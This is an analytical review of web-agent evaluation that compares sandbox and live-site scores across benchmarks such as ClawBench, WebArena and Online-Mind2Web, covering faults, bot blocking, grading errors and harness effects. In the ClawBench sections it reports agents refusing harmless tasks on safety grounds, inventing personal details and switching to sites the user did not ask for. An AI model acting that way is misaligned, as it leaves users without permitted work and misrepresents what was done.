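The injected faults are probably more frequent than real ones. At StressWeb's failure rate, an agent taking 62 steps would face about 22 failed actions, and most people would consider such a website broken. WAREX injects network, server and script errors because earlier studies found them to be common, but those studies date from 2005 to 2011 and the paper gives no rate from them.

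A realistic mix of faults wouldn't be enough to fill this gap, because predicting a live success rate also requires knowing how often faults occur. For example, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out a mix for testing agents that call software tools, in which 30% of the faults are timeouts, 25% are server errors and 20% come from sending too many requests. These percentages determine only which fault an agent meets once something goes wrong.

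Pop-ups are likely to be the most common of these faults, since many sites show a consent banner to every new visitor. Suppose half of live tasks include a pop-up that lowers the agent's success rate by a relative 20%, and one task in 20 includes a network or server error that lowers it by 60%. Pop-ups would then lower overall success by about 10% and errors by about 3%. We made up these frequencies for illustration, but they show why WAREX's drops of 70% or more are poor estimates of the live web's overall effect. The combined drop of about 13% would also be well below the drop of roughly a third that WebChoreArena's stronger models showed on live sites.

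WAREX's agents were weak even without faults. SteP completed 12.4% of the WebArena tasks, far below AgentOccam's 45.7%. A better agent might refresh the page without being told to, and so lose little more than a step to a brief network error. StressWeb and RealGUINoise show that stronger agents still complete fewer tasks when pop-ups and other disturbances appear, but the success rates WAREX reports for network and server errors all come from agents running GPT-4o.

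The experiments could also understate the harm. Bai and colleagues mostly tested one disturbance at a time, whereas a live page might load slowly and then show two pop-ups. If the effects of pop-ups and failed clicks multiplied, an agent would keep 0.80 × 0.86, or 69%, of its clean score. The combined loss could be larger if the agent can't tell which problem it's dealing with. The injected pop-ups are also limited to designs the researchers thought of.

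Failure records from live tests suggest that pop-ups, slow pages and server errors matter less for capable agents than other problems do. On Online-Mind2Web, mistakes with filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's errors. The remaining 42.3% covers every other kind of error, including any caused by pop-ups, slow pages or server errors. But the benchmark left out sites with strong bot protection, so its sites may also have been unusually easy to use in other ways.

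Evaluators could use existing tools to collect the missing data on how often faults occur on live sites. WAREX's proxy handled all the traffic in its fault-free run on WebVoyager's live sites, and a similar run could count naturally occurring timeouts and server errors. Counting pop-ups would also require checking the screenshots. Evaluators could then inject faults into a sandbox at the measured rates and see how much of an agent's gap between sandbox and live performance they reproduce.

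## How much do blocking, logins and final submissions lower success?

The best of eight models completed 33.3% of tasks in the main test of agents that place orders, make bookings and submit applications on live sites. Bot checks seem to have lowered its success rate by about 8 percentage points, so most of its failures would probably remain without them.

Waiting or refreshing may clear a server error, but it rarely helps with these obstacles. If a shop blocks an agent, or asks for a code sent to a phone the agent can't read, the agent can't finish the task. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web mostly avoid the problem because their tasks involve finding information, which seldom requires an account.

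### How ClawBench tests orders without placing them

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 153 state-changing tasks for 144 live platforms, including buying skincare products, applying to rent a flat and setting up a meeting poll. The team asked people which websites they used regularly and what they might want done there, then turned their suggestions into precise instructions.

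An online order usually becomes final when the browser sends one particular request to the site's server. For each task, a person first went through all the steps, and an annotator identified that last request by its address, type and required contents. During a test, a browser extension and a monitoring program save a copy of any matching request from the agent and block the request before it reaches the server. All earlier steps, such as searching, signing up and filling in forms, happen on the real site.

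The agent starts with a browser profile that has no cookies or history. It receives an invented person's details, a working email address and a fake payment card. The prompt includes permission for every action the task needs, including security-sensitive ones, and an instruction not to ask for confirmation. All eight models use the same harness, OpenClaw. A run ends after 30 minutes, or after five minutes without an action. A language model grades each run by comparing it with a person's run of the same task. In the main check, which covered two models, its grades matched those of human graders on 85% of runs for one model and 93% for the other.

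| Model | Success rate | Median browser actions | Median minutes | Failed by reaching the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | 9.9 | 17.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | 10.4 | 5.2% |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | 28.9 | 48.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% | 60 | 12.0 | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 63 | 9.6 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | 15.5 | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | 3.3 | 3.9% |
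| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | 7.6 | 7.2% |

All eight models failed 68 of the tasks, and no task was completed by all eight. People completed every task, but only because the team had excluded any that a person had not been able to finish. Their median time was 4.4 minutes per task.

The low scores have different causes. GLM-5 ran out of time in nearly half its runs, and a longer limit might have raised its score. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stopped acting in 131 of its 153 runs.

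GPT-5.4 ended 85 runs itself. In at least half of its runs, the browser sent no web requests, so the agent never reached the site and the live web can't have caused those failures. Zhang and colleagues mention that some agents refused harmless tasks because of their safety policies, but don't count the refusals. Refusals could explain many of GPT-5.4's early exits, but so could a fault in how the harness worked with that model.

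The newest published result is for a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms. TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard had one entry for this set in May 2026. The agent reached the final request in 63 tasks (48.5%), but the request had the right contents in only 24 (18.5%).

In the other 39 tasks, the agent got past any bot checks and logins but submitted something wrong. Typing the wrong delivery address is one way to fail at this stage. Checking only whether the agent had reached the last step would have more than doubled the reported success rate.

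### Which failures came from the site?

Zhang and colleagues read 26 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failed runs and labelled what went wrong. A few runs have more than one label. The last column of this table is our reading of their descriptions.

| Problem | Runs | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Bot check | 8 | Site |
| Stopped before the final submission | 7 | Agent, or the test itself |
| Stuck at login or sign-up | 5 | Unclear |
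| Wrong version of a product | 4 | Agent |
| Endless repetition on a changing page | 3 | Agent, made worse by the site |
| Invented personal details | 2 | Agent |

Bot checks are the clearest case of a failure caused by the site. On Zotero, a service for managing references, an invisible check rejected the agent's automated browser. A person had completed the same task in the same recording environment, so the task was possible.

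If bot checks caused the same share of all 102 of Claude's failures as in the sample, they stopped it on about 31 tasks, or a fifth of the benchmark. Had it completed those tasks at the same rate as the others, its success rate would have been 51/(153 − 31), or 41.8%, which gives the estimated reduction of 8 points. Because the sample is small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 17 points.

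The other models' results also limit how many of Claude's failures the sites can explain. Claude completed 51 of the 85 tasks that at least one model completed, so another model completed 34 of the 102 tasks Claude failed. A site might admit one visit and refuse the next, but the sites didn't make these 34 tasks impossible for every agent.

Agents can perform very differently on a site that blocks none of them, as the task of creating a meeting poll on the scheduling site Doodle shows. Qwen 3.5 created the poll in about four and a half minutes. GPT-5.4 couldn't work the calendar and gave up, offering to try a different scheduling site. Gemini 3 Flash sent the same kind of malformed command about 108 times until its time ran out.

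Some failures start with the site and get worse because of the agent's response. When GLM-5 tried to apply for a flat on the property site Zillow, it recognised a bot check but failed to get past it. It then moved to another rental site, typed "Toronto downtown" into the search box and went idle. An application there would have failed anyway, because the task specified Zillow. Other agents made similar substitutions, such as ordering through DoorDash when the user had asked for Uber Eats.

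### Stopping before the final submission

Six of the eight models often failed at the final confirmation step. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as hesitation, but the failure in their most detailed example may have another cause.

On the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, Claude put the right kinds of product in the basket and opened the checkout. The recording ended less than three minutes into the run, while Claude was typing the street address. The interceptor had matched an early request that the shop's software sent while the address was blank. An interception normally ends a run, so the test may have stopped Claude before it could finish.

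Some runs labelled "stopped before submission" may have ended because the interceptor mistook an earlier checkout request for the final one, which would be an error in the test set-up. In the runs people recorded, the interceptor caught every final request and blocked no ordinary page loads, but this doesn't rule out such false matches during checkout. Zhang and colleagues could check by counting how many of the "stopped before submission" runs ended just after an interception.

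The label for choosing the wrong product is also doubtful in at least one case. The printed instruction was to order a Big Mac and "one 20 pc McNuggets" from DoorDash. Claude added a 20-piece item, and the grader objected that it should have added two 10-piece ones. Claude also didn't complete the checkout, so the run would probably have failed anyway.

ClawBench counts stopping before submission as a failure because its prompt gives the agent full permission to submit. In ordinary use, hesitating can be the right behaviour, since many real requests are less explicit and a customer may prefer an agent that asks before it spends money.

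The site may also lack information the agent needs to decide. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to book a resort within a fixed budget. The page lists a nightly rate but not the tax, so the agent can read everything and still not know whether the stay is within budget.

They also had a program check the pages of 330 online shops for the full cost of an order delivered to New York. Using pages downloaded by their simpler test visitor, which doesn't run a full browser, the program could work out the total at only 18 shops. It marked the total as undetermined at 178, usually because of tax, and couldn't reach a verdict at the rest. The program's rules were often too strict. In an audit, an AI model agreed with only 57% of the failures the program had recorded for prices and other terms. The true number of shops with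 a clear total is therefore probably higher than 18, but an agent with a strict budget would still often have to guess or ask.

### Why the drop from WebArena and OSWorld is misleading

Agents score 65% to 75% on established sandboxed benchmarks, according to Neurohive's news article *ClawBench*. Claude's 33.3% on ClawBench is 32 to 42 points lower. Zhang and colleagues present the drop as evidence that success in controlled tests doesn't carry over to everyday tasks on live sites. That may be true, but the comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to live conditions.

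The benchmarks' tasks are very different. WebArena signs the agent in before it starts, while ClawBench may require it to create an account, read a verification email and copy details from a CV into a long form. On the insurance site Insurify, Qwen 3.5 had to get through about 40 screens to request quotes. A form like that would also be laborious on a perfect offline copy. OSWorld is even less comparable because it tests desktop software.

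If bot checks lower Claude's success rate by about 8 points, at least 24 points of the gap must come from something else. Live conditions, such as slow pages or unfamiliar login systems, may explain some of that. The rest would come from harder tasks, the harness, the grader and the time limit.

Claude's results also vary widely within ClawBench. It completed six of eight social-media tasks and 10 of 16 shopping tasks, but none of the eight job-search tasks. Blocking by the job sites Indeed and ZipRecruiter contributes to that spread. But job applications also tend to have long forms, and the results don't separate the effect of form length from that of blocking.

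GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on the sandboxed WebArena Verified and 6.5% on ClawBench, which uses live sites. But both of its published scores on Online-Mind2Web, also a live benchmark, are above 80%, so live sites alone don't seem to explain the low ClawBench score. Researchers could separate the effect of bot checks from the difficulty of the tasks by building copies of a few ClawBench sites with the same forms but no bot checks, then giving the same agents the same tasks there.

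### How often do sites refuse automated visitors?

Refusals are fairly rare when an agent only reads pages. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) sent several automated visitors to 2,000 popular websites between July and October 2026. Two were AI agents that used a small open-weight model to choose where to click. The others were conventional crawlers, which follow links by fixed rules. The team counted a page as denied if the site returned an error code meaning "forbidden" or "too many requests".

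On the sites' first pages, denial rates were 5.3% to 8.1% for the AI agents and 6.0% to 8.1% for the crawlers. At this stage, 86% of the sites refused no visitors.

The team also had 26 people browse some of the same sites. On the pages that both people and programs visited, the rates were:

| Visitor | First page denied | Later pages denied |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0% | At most 0.4% |
| AI agents | 3.5% | 0% |
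| Conventional crawlers | 4.3–7.8% | 1.7–7.2% |

Sites also denied access to people, so not every denial is aimed at bots. The AI agents' denial rate on first pages was half a percentage point higher than people's, a difference too small to mean much with this many participants.

A site that allows the first page of a visit may block later ones. On sites where one standard crawler saw at least six pages, its denial rate rose from 0.2% on the first page to 10.4% on the next five. The AI agents' rates didn't rise. The team traced the difference mainly to the software controlling the browser, and less to whether a language model chose the links. Two web agents built on the same model could therefore be blocked at different rates if their harnesses control the browser with different software.

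Blocking also varies with the company that delivers a site's pages. The same crawler was refused on 21.6% of later pages served through Cloudflare, a large network that offers bot protection, compared with 4.3% of other later pages.

These are shares of pages, and the share of tasks affected could be higher. If each page had an independent 5% chance of a denial, about 40% of ten-page tasks would include at least one. The real figure would be lower because denials tend to cluster on particular sites.

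The count also misses any block that a site delivers as an ordinary page, such as a CAPTCHA without an error code. Counting every sign of bot detection would overcount blocks, because hidden checks appeared on 17% to 24% of the AI agents' pages and the agents could usually continue.

Shops and travel companies seem to refuse automated visitors much more often. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tested the home pages of 555 businesses that two payment companies name as clients. They used a simple page-fetching program and a browser without a visible window, both of which openly identified themselves as bots. On 30 September 2026, neither could read the home page at 105 of the sites (18.9%).

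| Type of site | Home page unreadable to both visitors |
|---|---|
| Sports and venues | 8.0% |
| Lodging and hospitality | 8.4% |
| Retail | 29.2% |
| Travel and transport | 42.9% |
| All 555 sites | 18.9% |

The travel figure comes from only 35 sites. Not all of these failures are refusals. At 76 sites (13.7%), both visitors got a challenge, a block page or an error. The remaining sites failed for mixed reasons, including timeouts and published instructions for bots to stay away.

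The team chose not to test a bot that hid its identity, so the results can't show whether sites were blocking declared bots in particular, all automation, or traffic from the Canadian network the visits came from. A site that blocks an unknown bot might still allow one whose operator it can verify.

A smaller test suggests that agents are blocked less often when they work in the user's own browser. Three of four large merchants blocked bots that identified themselves from the pages showing their offers. All three let in an AI assistant that worked in a person's ordinary browser while the person approved each step. But at each of them, the published terms still left a total price or a refund condition unsettled.

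ClawBench's blocking rate of roughly a fifth is far above the rate for AI agents in the crawl study. This is most likely because ClawBench's tasks involve more sign-ups and payments, which sites have more reason to protect, and because its failure labels include CAPTCHAs. To predict how often an agent will fail to place an order, evaluators should therefore measure blocking during orders.

### Should a blocked run count as a failure?

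Suppose a site blocks 15% of an agent's runs and the agent completes 70% of the rest. The agent's success rate is 59.5% if blocked runs count as failures and 70% if the evaluator leaves them out.

Some evaluators retry blocked tasks. Awadallah and colleagues reran the Fara agents' blocked tasks without the hosted browser service used in the first attempt, but did not rerun tasks that had failed for other reasons. If two-thirds of the blocked tasks in the example were no longer blocked on the second attempt, 5% of all tasks would stay blocked and the success rate would be 66.5%.

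| Treatment of blocked runs | Success rate | Gap if the sandbox score is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 59.5% | 10.5 points |
| Try them once more | 66.5% | 3.5 points |
| Leave them out | 70% | 0 points |

The agent behaves the same way in all three rows before any rerun, but the gap between sandbox and live performance ranges from zero to more than 10 points.

For a customer, the first row is usually the most relevant, because an agent that can't get into a shop's site can't buy anything there. The other rows are better for comparing models, since blocking depends partly on the evaluator's browser and network. Leaving out blocked runs can still overstate an agent's ability if the sites that block it also have the hardest tasks. Reporting the share of blocked runs next to the success rate would let readers calculate the rate with and without them.

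Online-Mind2Web excludes heavily protected sites before testing starts. Its scores are therefore closer to the last row, but nobody can convert them to the first row because the benchmark has no data on how often agents would be blocked on the excluded sites.

ClawBench counts an unsolved CAPTCHA as a failure but is more lenient about other barriers. When a site demands a phone number during sign-up, the agent passes if it has done everything correctly up to that point. An agent can also pass after trying to pay with a fake card, even though the payment fails.

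These rules have a large effect. The eight models' success rates correspond to 215 passes in 1,224 runs, or 17.6%. The interceptor caught a final request in only 111 runs, and some of those failed. So in at least 104 of the passes, nearly half, the agent never sent the request that would have completed the task. If a pass required that request, the models' average success rate would be at most 9.1%. The benchmark's second set of tasks does require it, which is one reason the two sets' scores aren't comparable.

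Awadallah and colleagues made a similar choice for their live benchmark, WebTailBench. The original grader penalised agents for stopping at a page that asked for customer details, even when the only way to continue was to invent them. The revised grader counts stopping there as a success if the user hasn't supplied the details. This avoids rewarding invented details, but a booking task can count as successful without a booking. The GPT-5.4 agent's 57.4% counts any such stops as successes.

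### What live benchmarks leave out

Even a test on real sites covers only the tasks that evaluators can run safely and repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues removed several kinds of task from ClawBench:

- tasks with a mandatory phone code, a government-ID check or another strict test that the user is human
- real payments and paid subscriptions that the interceptor couldn't safely stop
- tasks with several irreversible steps, since the interceptor blocks only one request
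- changes to account settings that the team couldn't contain
- sites that were unavailable or restricted to certain regions

The screening missed some tasks that needed a one-time code, a confirmed email address or saved billing details at the last step, on sites including the video service Crunchyroll and the project-management tool Asana. No model completed these tasks.

The remaining tasks also leave out what happens after the user presses "Pay". A bank might ask the customer to approve the purchase in an app, or the shop might report that the item has just sold out, and the agent would have to respond without paying twice. ClawBench can't test this because the order never reaches the shop. It also has few phone-only or non-English tasks.

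These exclusions can make a live score overstate how often an agent would succeed in ordinary use. If an agent completes a third of a benchmark's tasks, but one in ten of a user's real tasks needs an identity check it can't pass, it will complete about 30% of the user's tasks. The one-in-ten figure is hypothetical, and none of these studies measures how common such checks are in everyday tasks.

Other features of the test lower the score. A regular customer's browser has cookies, saved addresses and accounts with a purchase history, while ClawBench's agent has none of these and uses a disposable email address. The customer can also enter a phone code when the site asks for one. An agent working in that customer's browser might therefore complete some tasks that ClawBench's agents failed, and some that the benchmark had to exclude. To measure this, an evaluator would have to run the same tasks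 with and without a person present and record every time the person stepped in.

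## How much of the gap comes from grading and test set-up?

Grading errors and differences in test set-up can change scores by as much as the published gaps. In one audit, WebArena's automatic grader rejected between 16% and 25% of the tasks that GPT-5.5 had completed correctly. WebFovea's developer raised the same model's score on live sites from 31 to 57 by changing the harness. A rough correction for grading errors changes one of Operator's gaps from negative to positive.

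### How grading errors change a gap

A false rejection fails a run that did what the user asked, and a false acceptance passes a run that didn't. If *t* is the agent's true success rate, *r* is the share of correct runs that the grader rejects, and *a* is the share of incorrect runs that it accepts, then:

observed rate = *t*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *t*)*a*

Suppose an agent truly completes 60% of tasks in a sandbox and 50% on live sites, a gap of 10 points. The sandbox grader follows strict rules, so it rejects 15% of correct runs but accepts 2% of incorrect ones. The observed sandbox rate is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.02, or 51.8%. The live grader is a language model that rejects 10% of correct runs and accepts 15% of incorrect ones, so the observed live rate is 0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.15, or 52.5%. The observed gap is −0.7 points, so the live sites look slightly easier.

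False acceptances matter most for weak agents and false rejections for strong ones. With the live grader in this example, an agent that completed nothing would score 15% and a perfect agent would score 90%.

If a grader wrongly rejects a fraction *r* of successful runs and wrongly accepts a fraction *a* of failed ones, the true success rate is (observed rate − *a*)/(1 − *r* − *a*), but few benchmarks publish both error rates.

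### Correct work that WebArena's grader rejects

*WebChoreArena* reviews part of the original WebArena to estimate the highest score an agent could reach. Of the 684 tasks outside the map site, it examines the 229 that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed. About 134 of these were faulty. In 75 the instruction was ambiguous or the annotation was wrong, and in 59 the problem was the grading check. The faulty tasks make up about 20% of the 684, so the paper expects scores to stall near 80%.

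One task is to buy the highest-rated product in a category for under $20. An agent bought a product with a 100% rating but failed because, according to the answer key, the site can't sort by rating and the category has too many products. Other tasks require an exact match, but the agent is never told to return only the answer, so a few extra words can make a correct answer fail.

The 80% ceiling is approximate. The team didn't review tasks that at least one agent had passed, and some of those may be faulty too. But an agent can sometimes pass a faulty task by reading an ambiguous instruction the way the task's author did.

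A more recent audit measured the effect on one model's scores. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on a 165-task subset of WebArena, and human reviewers checked every run that the grader had failed. The reviewers overturned a verdict only if evidence beyond the agent's own claim of success, such as the site's state or screenshots, showed that the agent had met the request.

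| Set-up | Passed by the grader | Correct after review | Correct runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 (29.7%) | 58 (35.2%) | 15.5% |
| 15 steps, with task guides | 49 (29.7%) | 61 (37.0%) | 19.7% |
| 25 steps | 43 (26.1%) | 57 (34.5%) | 24.6% |
| 25 steps, with task guides | 51 (30.9%) | 63 (38.2%) | 19.0% |

The reviewers didn't recheck the runs that the grader had passed, so the success rates in the table count all of them as correct. If the grader passed any by mistake, the true rates are lower.

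Grading errors also distorted a comparison within the sandbox. By the grader's scores, the agent without guides completed six fewer tasks when the step limit was raised from 15 to 25. After the review, the difference was only one task.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) audited runs that several benchmarks had graded as failures. Two language models labelled each run, and people reviewed every run where the models disagreed, plus a sample of the rest. On WebArena, the agent had completed the task in 5 of the 23 runs graded as failures. On WorkArena, whose grader checks database records, the audit found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs.

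The audit also covered AssistantBench, which asks questions about the live web. None of the 23 failures checked was a correct answer marked wrong, but in five cases the task was broken, for instance because a search engine had stopped working or showed a CAPTCHA.

These are shares of failed runs, so they aren't comparable with the last column of the table. Gan and colleagues' reviewers overturned 47 of 468 failures, or 10%, but those 47 runs made up 20% of all correct runs. The WebArena sample in the second audit is also small, so its result of 5 out of 23 is consistent with a true share from about 10% to 42%.

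### What WebArena Verified repaired

*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks in the original benchmark, clarified ambiguous instructions and fixed checks that didn't match the instructions. The original grader often looked for certain words anywhere in the answer. The new one converts values to a standard form and then compares them by type, so it should accept the same price or date written in different ways. For tasks that change a site, it checks the stored data. Agents must also give their answers in a fixed format with a status code.

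The repairs reduced false rejections by "approximately 11%" for the one baseline agent the team tested. This could mean 11 percentage points or 11% of the earlier false rejections. In the second case, most of the false rejections would remain.

It's also hard to tell how much the repairs changed the scores of strong agents. Operator's 58.1% comes from the original WebArena, while GPT-5.4's 67.3% and Kimi K3's 71.6% come from the repaired edition. The higher scores could reflect better models, better grading or both.

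Evaluators could separate the effect of grading from that of test set-up by grading the same runs twice, once with the original grader and once with ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*. Its documentation explains how to regrade saved runs without the websites. The comparison would work best for tasks whose instructions haven't changed.

Some developers have made their own changes to WebArena, so two scores labelled "WebArena" may come from different versions of the test. *Surfer 2*, for example, corrected some of the tasks and used language-model judging to make the text checks stricter in some cases and more flexible in others.

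### Incorrect work that sandbox graders accept

Sandbox graders also pass answers that should fail, though researchers have measured this less. *Surfer 2* counts 176 WebArena tasks that only require the answer to include certain words and 45 that require an exact match. An agent could pass a test that only checks for certain words by naming every product in a category, without knowing which one was right.

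Changes left over from earlier runs can also produce false acceptances. If one run has already posted the required comment, the next may pass without doing anything. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) reports six such false successes in its own sandbox tests, and removing them reversed one of its findings. It reports none in 37 audited WebArena runs.

Careful task design seems to prevent most grading errors. WebChoreArena's instructions specify the format of the answer, and only 24 of its 532 tasks need a language model to judge whether the wording is equivalent. People agreed with that judge in 70 of 72 cases. In TimeWarp, Ishmam and Marino found 99.87% agreement between their rule-based checks and a GPT-5.1 judge. The rules and the judge could share some mistakes, but frequent formatting errors are unlikely given this agreement.

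### How often live graders agree with people

Live graders have to rely on evidence from the run itself. WebVoyager's grader doesn't receive the agent's list of actions, so an agent that invents a plausible answer may pass.

Xue and colleagues' WebJudge works in three steps. A language model first lists the task's requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating. It then scores each screenshot from 1 to 5 for relevance and keeps the useful ones. Finally, it decides whether the selected screenshots and the list of actions show that the agent met every requirement.

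WebJudge's verdicts match those of human graders on about 85% of runs, and its success rates differ from theirs by an average of 3.8 percentage points. The difference in success rates is much smaller than the 15% disagreement because false acceptances and false rejections partly cancel out. Human graders passed 184 of Operator's 300 runs, and WebJudge passed nine fewer. If they disagreed on 15% of these runs, or 45, WebJudge would have wrongly rejected 27 and wrongly accepted 18. That would be about 15% of the correct runs and 16% of the incorrect ones.

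High agreement can hide a grader that fails to recognise success. Zhang and colleagues published enough data on ClawBench's grader to calculate both kinds of error for two agents:

| Agent | Passed by the grader | Passed by people | Agreement | Correct runs rejected | Incorrect runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 53 | 93.5% | 6 of 53 | 4 of 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 13 | 85.0% | 13 of 13 | 10 of 140 |

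For GPT-5.4, the grader and the people never passed the same run. They still agreed on 85% of runs because both failed most of them. A grader that failed every run would have agreed with people more often, on 140 of 153 runs (91.5%). This mismatch is strange enough that the records may contain an error. If the figures are right, GPT-5.4's total number of passes is roughly correct, but the list of tasks it completed is wrong.

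ClawBench's grader runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same model as the highest-scoring agent. It passed slightly fewer of that agent's runs than human graders did, so using the same model doesn't seem to have inflated the agent's score.

Live graders reject correct work when their answer keys are out of date. In the 100 public tasks from WebRetriever's third protocol, Han found 13 whose reference answers no longer matched the site or used a different definition, such as a 20-year instead of a 100-year measure of global warming. Han's network also couldn't reach 16 sites. Some tasks may have had both problems, but a perfect agent could have lost up to 29 points, more than it would lose to WebArena's faulty tasks.

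Publishing both error rates would be more useful than agreement alone. *Building verifiers for computer use agents*, a post by Browserbase, which sells browser infrastructure, describes a set of 246 human-labelled runs for measuring these rates. The rates will still vary between agents, so evaluators should have people check a sample of passes and failures for each agent they compare.

### The same model in different harnesses

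The Tokyo team ran GPT-5 on WebChoreArena's sandboxed tasks with four harnesses. The model scored 48.3% in BrowserGym, 47.9% in ColorBrowserAgent, 45.1% in AgentOccam and 33.1% in OpenHands. This 15-point spread is nearly as large as the 17-point gap between GPT-5's sandbox and live scores.

Settings within a harness can matter even more. On a sample of 102 tasks, GPT-5 scored 50.0% with BrowserGym's usual actions but 19.6% when it had to write Python code to control the browser. Lowering the model's reasoning effort cut its success on memory-heavy tasks from 44.4% to 5.6%. A comparison between sandbox and live scores is therefore hard to interpret if the two runs share only the model's name.

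Gan and colleagues tested written site guides similar to the tips that OpenAI gave Operator on WebArena. The guides describe useful menus, required fields and points to check without revealing the answer. GPT-5.5's corrected score was 1.8 points higher with the guides under a 15-step limit and 3.6 points higher under a 25-step limit, but either difference could easily be due to chance.

**Step and time limits.** Gan and colleagues found almost no benefit from raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps once people had corrected the grades. Many of the failed runs involved endless scrolling, which extra steps wouldn't fix. Han, by contrast, tried eight selected live tasks with limits of 40 and 80 steps. The agent solved four with the 80-step limit and at most one with the 40-step limit, although only two of those four took more than 40 steps.

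Han's first competition entry ran out of time after 79 of 100 tasks. The second finished 97 and scored 10 points higher, and Han attributes about 7 of those points to completing more tasks. A time limit on the whole test can therefore lower the score without making any one task harder.

**Retries.** D'Oro and colleagues object to scoring agents that operate software by the best of several attempts. An evaluator can discard failed code without harm, but a web agent may have changed something before it failed. A sandbox can undo a wrong order before the next attempt, while a live shop may have started packing it.

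### When the model is right but the click misses

A harness error can look like poor reasoning. In Han's starting code, for example, shrunken screenshots caused misplaced clicks, and none of the 1,312 clicks landed in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the window.

In a check on a real page, the old code missed three targets by 122 to 189 pixels, and the corrected code came within 5 pixels of each. The version with this fix hit its step limit in 4% of the practice tasks, down from 67%.

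The software also mishandled typing. The model's instructions included a way to press Enter after entering text, but the software ignored that part of the command, which affected 22% of typing actions. A grader who saw only the screenshots might have concluded that the agent didn't know how to submit a search.

An agent that selects page elements by number would have avoided the faulty clicks. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* also reports that, in its harness, actions using screen coordinates succeeded far less often than those using element numbers.

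A harness can also raise a live score by allowing shortcuts. An early version of Han's agent could open any web address, and 58% of its correct answers on 70 practice tasks came from shortcuts such as search engines or direct requests to a site's data service. Han removed these options because the competition required agents to use the site's own pages. A shortcut may be acceptable to a customer who just wants the answer, but it is little evidence of whether the agent can operate the site.

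### Run-to-run variation and sample size

Language models can choose different actions each time they attempt a task, and live pages can change between attempts, so a single run can't show how much the score would vary. Princeton's leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web* gives the lowest and highest results for agents with several runs. The range from two or three runs is useful, but it isn't a 95% confidence interval, even though the site calls it a confidence interval.

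D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for success rates based on few attempts. With an observed rate *p*, *n* attempts and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The Wilson interval is most useful for scores near 0% or 100%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed none of ClawBench's eight job-search tasks. The usual formula gives that score a margin of error of zero, as if the agent could never complete such a task, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 32%.

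Neither formula accounts for tasks that tend to succeed or fail together. In simulations, D'Oro and colleagues found that intervals calculated as if tasks were independent could miss the true success rate more than half the time. WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, an average of about 3.4 tasks each. If results within a template had a correlation of 0.5, the benchmark would carry about as much information as 372 independent tasks, and the margin of error for a 60% score would grow from 3.4 to 5.0 points. The 0.5 is an illustrative value, but evaluators could estimate the actual correlation from their own results.

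D'Oro and colleagues use a hierarchical bootstrap to deal with this. It repeatedly draws new samples of the tasks within each app, and of the variations and runs within each task, then recalculates the overall score. The spread of these scores gives the interval. The method treats the apps as fixed, so it doesn't show how well an agent would do on different apps.

More runs reduce random variation but don't fix a biased grader. If an evaluator repeated WebArena's faulty tasks a hundred times, the average success rate would be more precise but still wrong.

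### Which published gaps survive?

Gan and colleagues' data imply rejection rates of 15.5% to 24.6%, which give a rough way to correct scores from the original WebArena. The corrected scores are only indicative, because they assume no false acceptances and apply GPT-5.5's rates to other agents.

WebVoyager's scores also need correcting. *Emergence WebVoyager* audits the benchmark, criticises its ambiguous tasks and the differences in how teams run them, and introduces a revised version. Operator scored 68.6% on the revised version, compared with the 87.0% OpenAI had reported. Its success rate ranged from 35% on Booking.com to 100% on Apple's site.

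| Comparison | Published gap | Gap after rough correction |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, WebArena and Online-Mind2Web | −3.2 | 7 to 16 |
| Operator, WebArena and WebVoyager | −28.9 | 0 to 8 |
| GPT-4o in AgentOccam, WebArena and WebDS | 40.9 | 49 to 56 |

The first two corrections raise Operator's sandbox score from 58.1% to between 69% and 77%. The live score in the first row comes from human graders, so we didn't correct it. The second row uses the revised WebVoyager score. Neither original gap is good evidence that the live web was easier for Operator. The corrected gaps don't show that it was harder either, because the tasks still differ.

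AgentOccam's drop on WebDS is too large for grading to explain. Even if the sandbox score is left uncorrected, WebDS's grader would have had to reject almost 90% of correct runs to produce it. A gap remains after accounting for grading, but it probably comes from WebDS's harder tasks.

GPT-5.4's gap of −16.1 points between WebArena Verified and Online-Mind2Web probably isn't just a result of grading errors either. For the agent to be equally successful on both, WebJudge would have had to accept about half of its incorrect live runs, or the repaired sandbox grader would have had to reject about a fifth of its correct sandbox runs. Errors of both kinds could combine to produce the gap, but a simpler explanation is that the live tasks are easier. Grading doesn't explain Claude's low score on ClawBench, where human graders gave it 34.6% instead of 33.3%.

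GPT-5's 17-point drop from WebChoreArena's sandbox to live sites is less certain. If the live grader rejected 20% of correct runs, the true live success rate would be about 39% and the gap about 9 points, too small to distinguish from chance with only 70 live tasks.

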